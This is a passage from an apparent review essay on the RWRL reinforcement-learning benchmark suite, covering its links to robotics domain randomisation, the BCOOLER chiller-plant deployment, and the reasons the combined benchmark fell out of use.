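Many roboticists train with varied physics and simulated delays, but the practice predates the suite and so may not reflect its influence. Chen and colleagues credit randomised dynamics to Peng and colleagues (2018), and the modelling of actuators and latency to Tan and colleagues (2018). Both groups wanted policies trained in simulation to work on physical robots. The rllab benchmark had already included delays and varied physics in 2016.

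Mankowitz, Levine and Hester, who co-wrote the 2020 RWRL paper, had worked on altered physics before they built the suite. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), they and their colleagues trained agents for the worst case among several versions of a simulator. These agents outperformed ordinary ones in nine MuJoCo domains with altered physics. They also compared their approach with domain randomisation, the alternative that roboticists were using.

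Teams that work with hardware often run into these problems on their own machines. *RealAnt* (2020) describes a cheap four-legged robot that learned to walk and turn from less than ten minutes of data per task. Cheap webcams introduced delays and the robot's position estimates were noisy, so the team tested both problems in simulation, much as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had a few months earlier. They also gave the agent a stack of recent observations, which let it cope with delays of ten steps, or half a second. D4PG, which apparently had no such memory, had struggled at nine steps.

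*EAGERx* (2024) found that ignoring delays can make a policy fail on hardware even when the task is simple. Its experiments include a pendulum swing-up with 20 decisions a second, box pushing, and landing a small drone on a slope. All the policies were trained in simulation and ran on the real systems without further training. Simulating the delays and randomising the physics restored the performance lost to the mismatch between simulation and hardware.

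Domain randomisation is now so common that other fields borrow it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) calls it a standard response in robotics and applies it to software agents that use online tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and faulty actuators with temporary tool errors. In legged robotics, the Go2 quadruped described earlier trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues review work on the gap between simulators and robots, including humanoids, and cite Peng, Tan and later robotics papers but not the RWRL suite.

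These methods predate the suite, though it may have helped to spread them. In December 2020, for example, the NeurIPS conference held a workshop called The Challenges of Real World Reinforcement Learning, which Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) introduced in *Introduction and Overview*. But roboticists had a strong reason to adopt the methods anyway, because a policy trained without them may fail on a real robot.

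A roboticist adds delays during training to make one policy work on one machine. The suite's creators wanted researchers to report how different algorithms perform under the same delays. Roboticists can routinely train with delays without ever publishing such a comparison.

### A deployment that resembles the nine challenges

The clearest sign of the suites' influence outside benchmarks is a project to cool commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, BCOOLER. It ran the chiller plants that supply cold water for air conditioning at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

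Every five minutes, BCOOLER evaluates about 100,000 possible settings. A group of neural networks predicts how much energy each would use and whether it would break a limit. The agent discards settings predicted to be unsafe and usually picks one with low predicted energy use. BCOOLER alternated days with the plant's existing rule-based controller, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Over three months at each site, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It kept within the limits about as often as the existing controller.

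Luo and colleagues list six challenges of their own and note that the 2019 paper had identified more general forms of several of them. Four of the six have a close match among the nine:

| Challenge at the plants | Closest of the nine | What the team faced |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Limited samples | About 300 data points a day and no accurate simulator |
| Complex constraints | Constraints | 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements |
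| Changing conditions | Partial observability and changing dynamics | Clogged equipment and drifting sensors |
| Fast decisions | Acting in real time | One minute to choose each action |
| Different operating modes | None | Cold weather allows cooling without the compressors |
| Effects on several time scales | Delays, in part | Water flow responds in minutes, but balancing the use of the chillers takes weeks |

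The resemblance is weak evidence that the list influenced anyone else. Paduraru, Li and Mankowitz worked on both this project and the RWRL suite, and the 2019 paper had already used data-centre cooling as an example. Experience with cooling systems may instead have shaped the list.

The project does support some of the suite's design. A chiller loses efficiency over months as its heat exchanger clogs, then recovers at once when someone cleans it, and the suite's cyclic schedule has the same pattern. But the plant's temperature sensors drifted gradually and jumped when someone recalibrated them, whereas the suite adds a new random error at every step.

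Luo and colleagues say they found their fixes only by spending considerable time with cooling experts and running the agent on real plants. In one case, the existing controller had often used the same settings, so a model trained on its records learned to ignore the agent's actions. The model still predicted the recorded energy use well, so its average error didn't reveal the problem. To catch this, the team wrote tests based on what engineers know about chillers, such as how energy use should change when the target temperature moves by half a degree Fahrenheit.

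The experiments were short, and the weather and equipment kept changing, so the researchers couldn't measure how much each fix helped. This is a good argument for simulated benchmarks, because in a simulator researchers can remove one fix at a time and hold everything else constant.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats BCOOLER as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. If BCOOLER found no safe action, it returned control to the existing system, a fallback that the combined benchmark doesn't provide.

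### Are the benchmarks too small and synthetic?

*AlphaStar Unplugged* criticizes RWRL and similar benchmarks as too small and synthetic. One of its co-authors, Caglar Gulcehre, had also led one of those benchmarks, *RL Unplugged*.

The StarCraft data contain 3.5 billion observations from 1.4 million games, while the largest RWRL log contains 20 million steps. But a small log may be more realistic for a machine. A month at one of the cooling plants produced only about 10,000 examples, fewer than the 500,000 steps in the full cart-pole log. More data would make the RWRL logs less like the records that Luo and colleagues used.

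The complaint that the data are synthetic is stronger. Partly trained agents generated the RWRL logs in a simulator, whereas the cooling records came from real plants, controlled sometimes by fixed rules and sometimes by BCOOLER, and the StarCraft data came from human players. *AlphaStar Unplugged* also found that several algorithms with good results on small benchmarks did badly on StarCraft. Critic-regularised regression (CRR), the better of the two learners in the RWRL offline experiment, won about 83% of its games against the game's built-in opponent, while plain behaviour cloning won 88%. A ranking on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another. But StarCraft is also a simulation, and its rankings may predict performance in a cooling plant no better than the RWRL rankings do.

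### Why the combined benchmark faded

Google Research stopped maintaining the suite soon after releasing it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Real-World RL Benchmark Suite*, a record of the code repository, the last update came on 11 August 2020, less than five months after the repository was created and a day before Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold announced the suite on the company's blog. By early 2025, 352 people had starred (bookmarked) the repository on GitHub and 29 had made their own copies. SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite*, a later record, shows 364 stars and no issues or pull requests in the previous month.

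Other software from the same companies has had more attention. The control software that the suite extends had 4,611 stars and an update in June 2026, according to Good First Issue's *google deepmind*. MuJoCo Playground, a newer DeepMind library for training robots in simulation, had 1,339 stars and four releases after about a year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *MuJoCo Playground*. But the RWRL suite isn't unusual among research benchmarks. Ecosyste.ms' *ROBEL* shows that another Google Research benchmark, for low-cost robots, was last updated in November 2020, about 14 months after it was created.

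The instructions are out of date because the suite hasn't been maintained. One of its example agents needs TensorFlow 1.15, released in 2019, and the examples look for a MuJoCo licence key, although MuJoCo has been free since 2021. The suite has no leaderboard. Its front page refers readers to a paper for the best scores, but the page hasn't changed since August 2020, so it doesn't include Sampled MuZero's results from 2021.

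The amount of computation required is another obstacle. To match the original experiments, a researcher has to train each agent for 30 million steps on 12 tasks with five random seeds, or 1.8 billion steps in total. A computer that simulated 1,000 steps a second would need three weeks for the simulation alone. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left two popular algorithms out of their own experiments because of the computation required. Queeney and Benosman trained each method for 25 million steps in total, 72 times fewer.

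Poor upkeep and the missing leaderboard can't fully explain why the combined benchmark faded, because they also affected the safety constraints, which researchers kept using. The amount of computation required fits the pattern better, since the only two full runs came from a large company laboratory. But smaller runs were possible. Rajeswar and colleagues used only about two million frames per run by retraining the competing agents for fewer frames instead of comparing with the published scores.

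The combined benchmark also suits few research questions. A score on its tasks is poor evidence that a new method handles delays, because the score also depends on noise, sensor faults and changing physics. A method that handles one of these problems well could barely improve the score. The safety constraints are easier to use because a researcher can switch them on alone, vary one physical parameter and measure exactly what a safe-learning method is designed to achieve.
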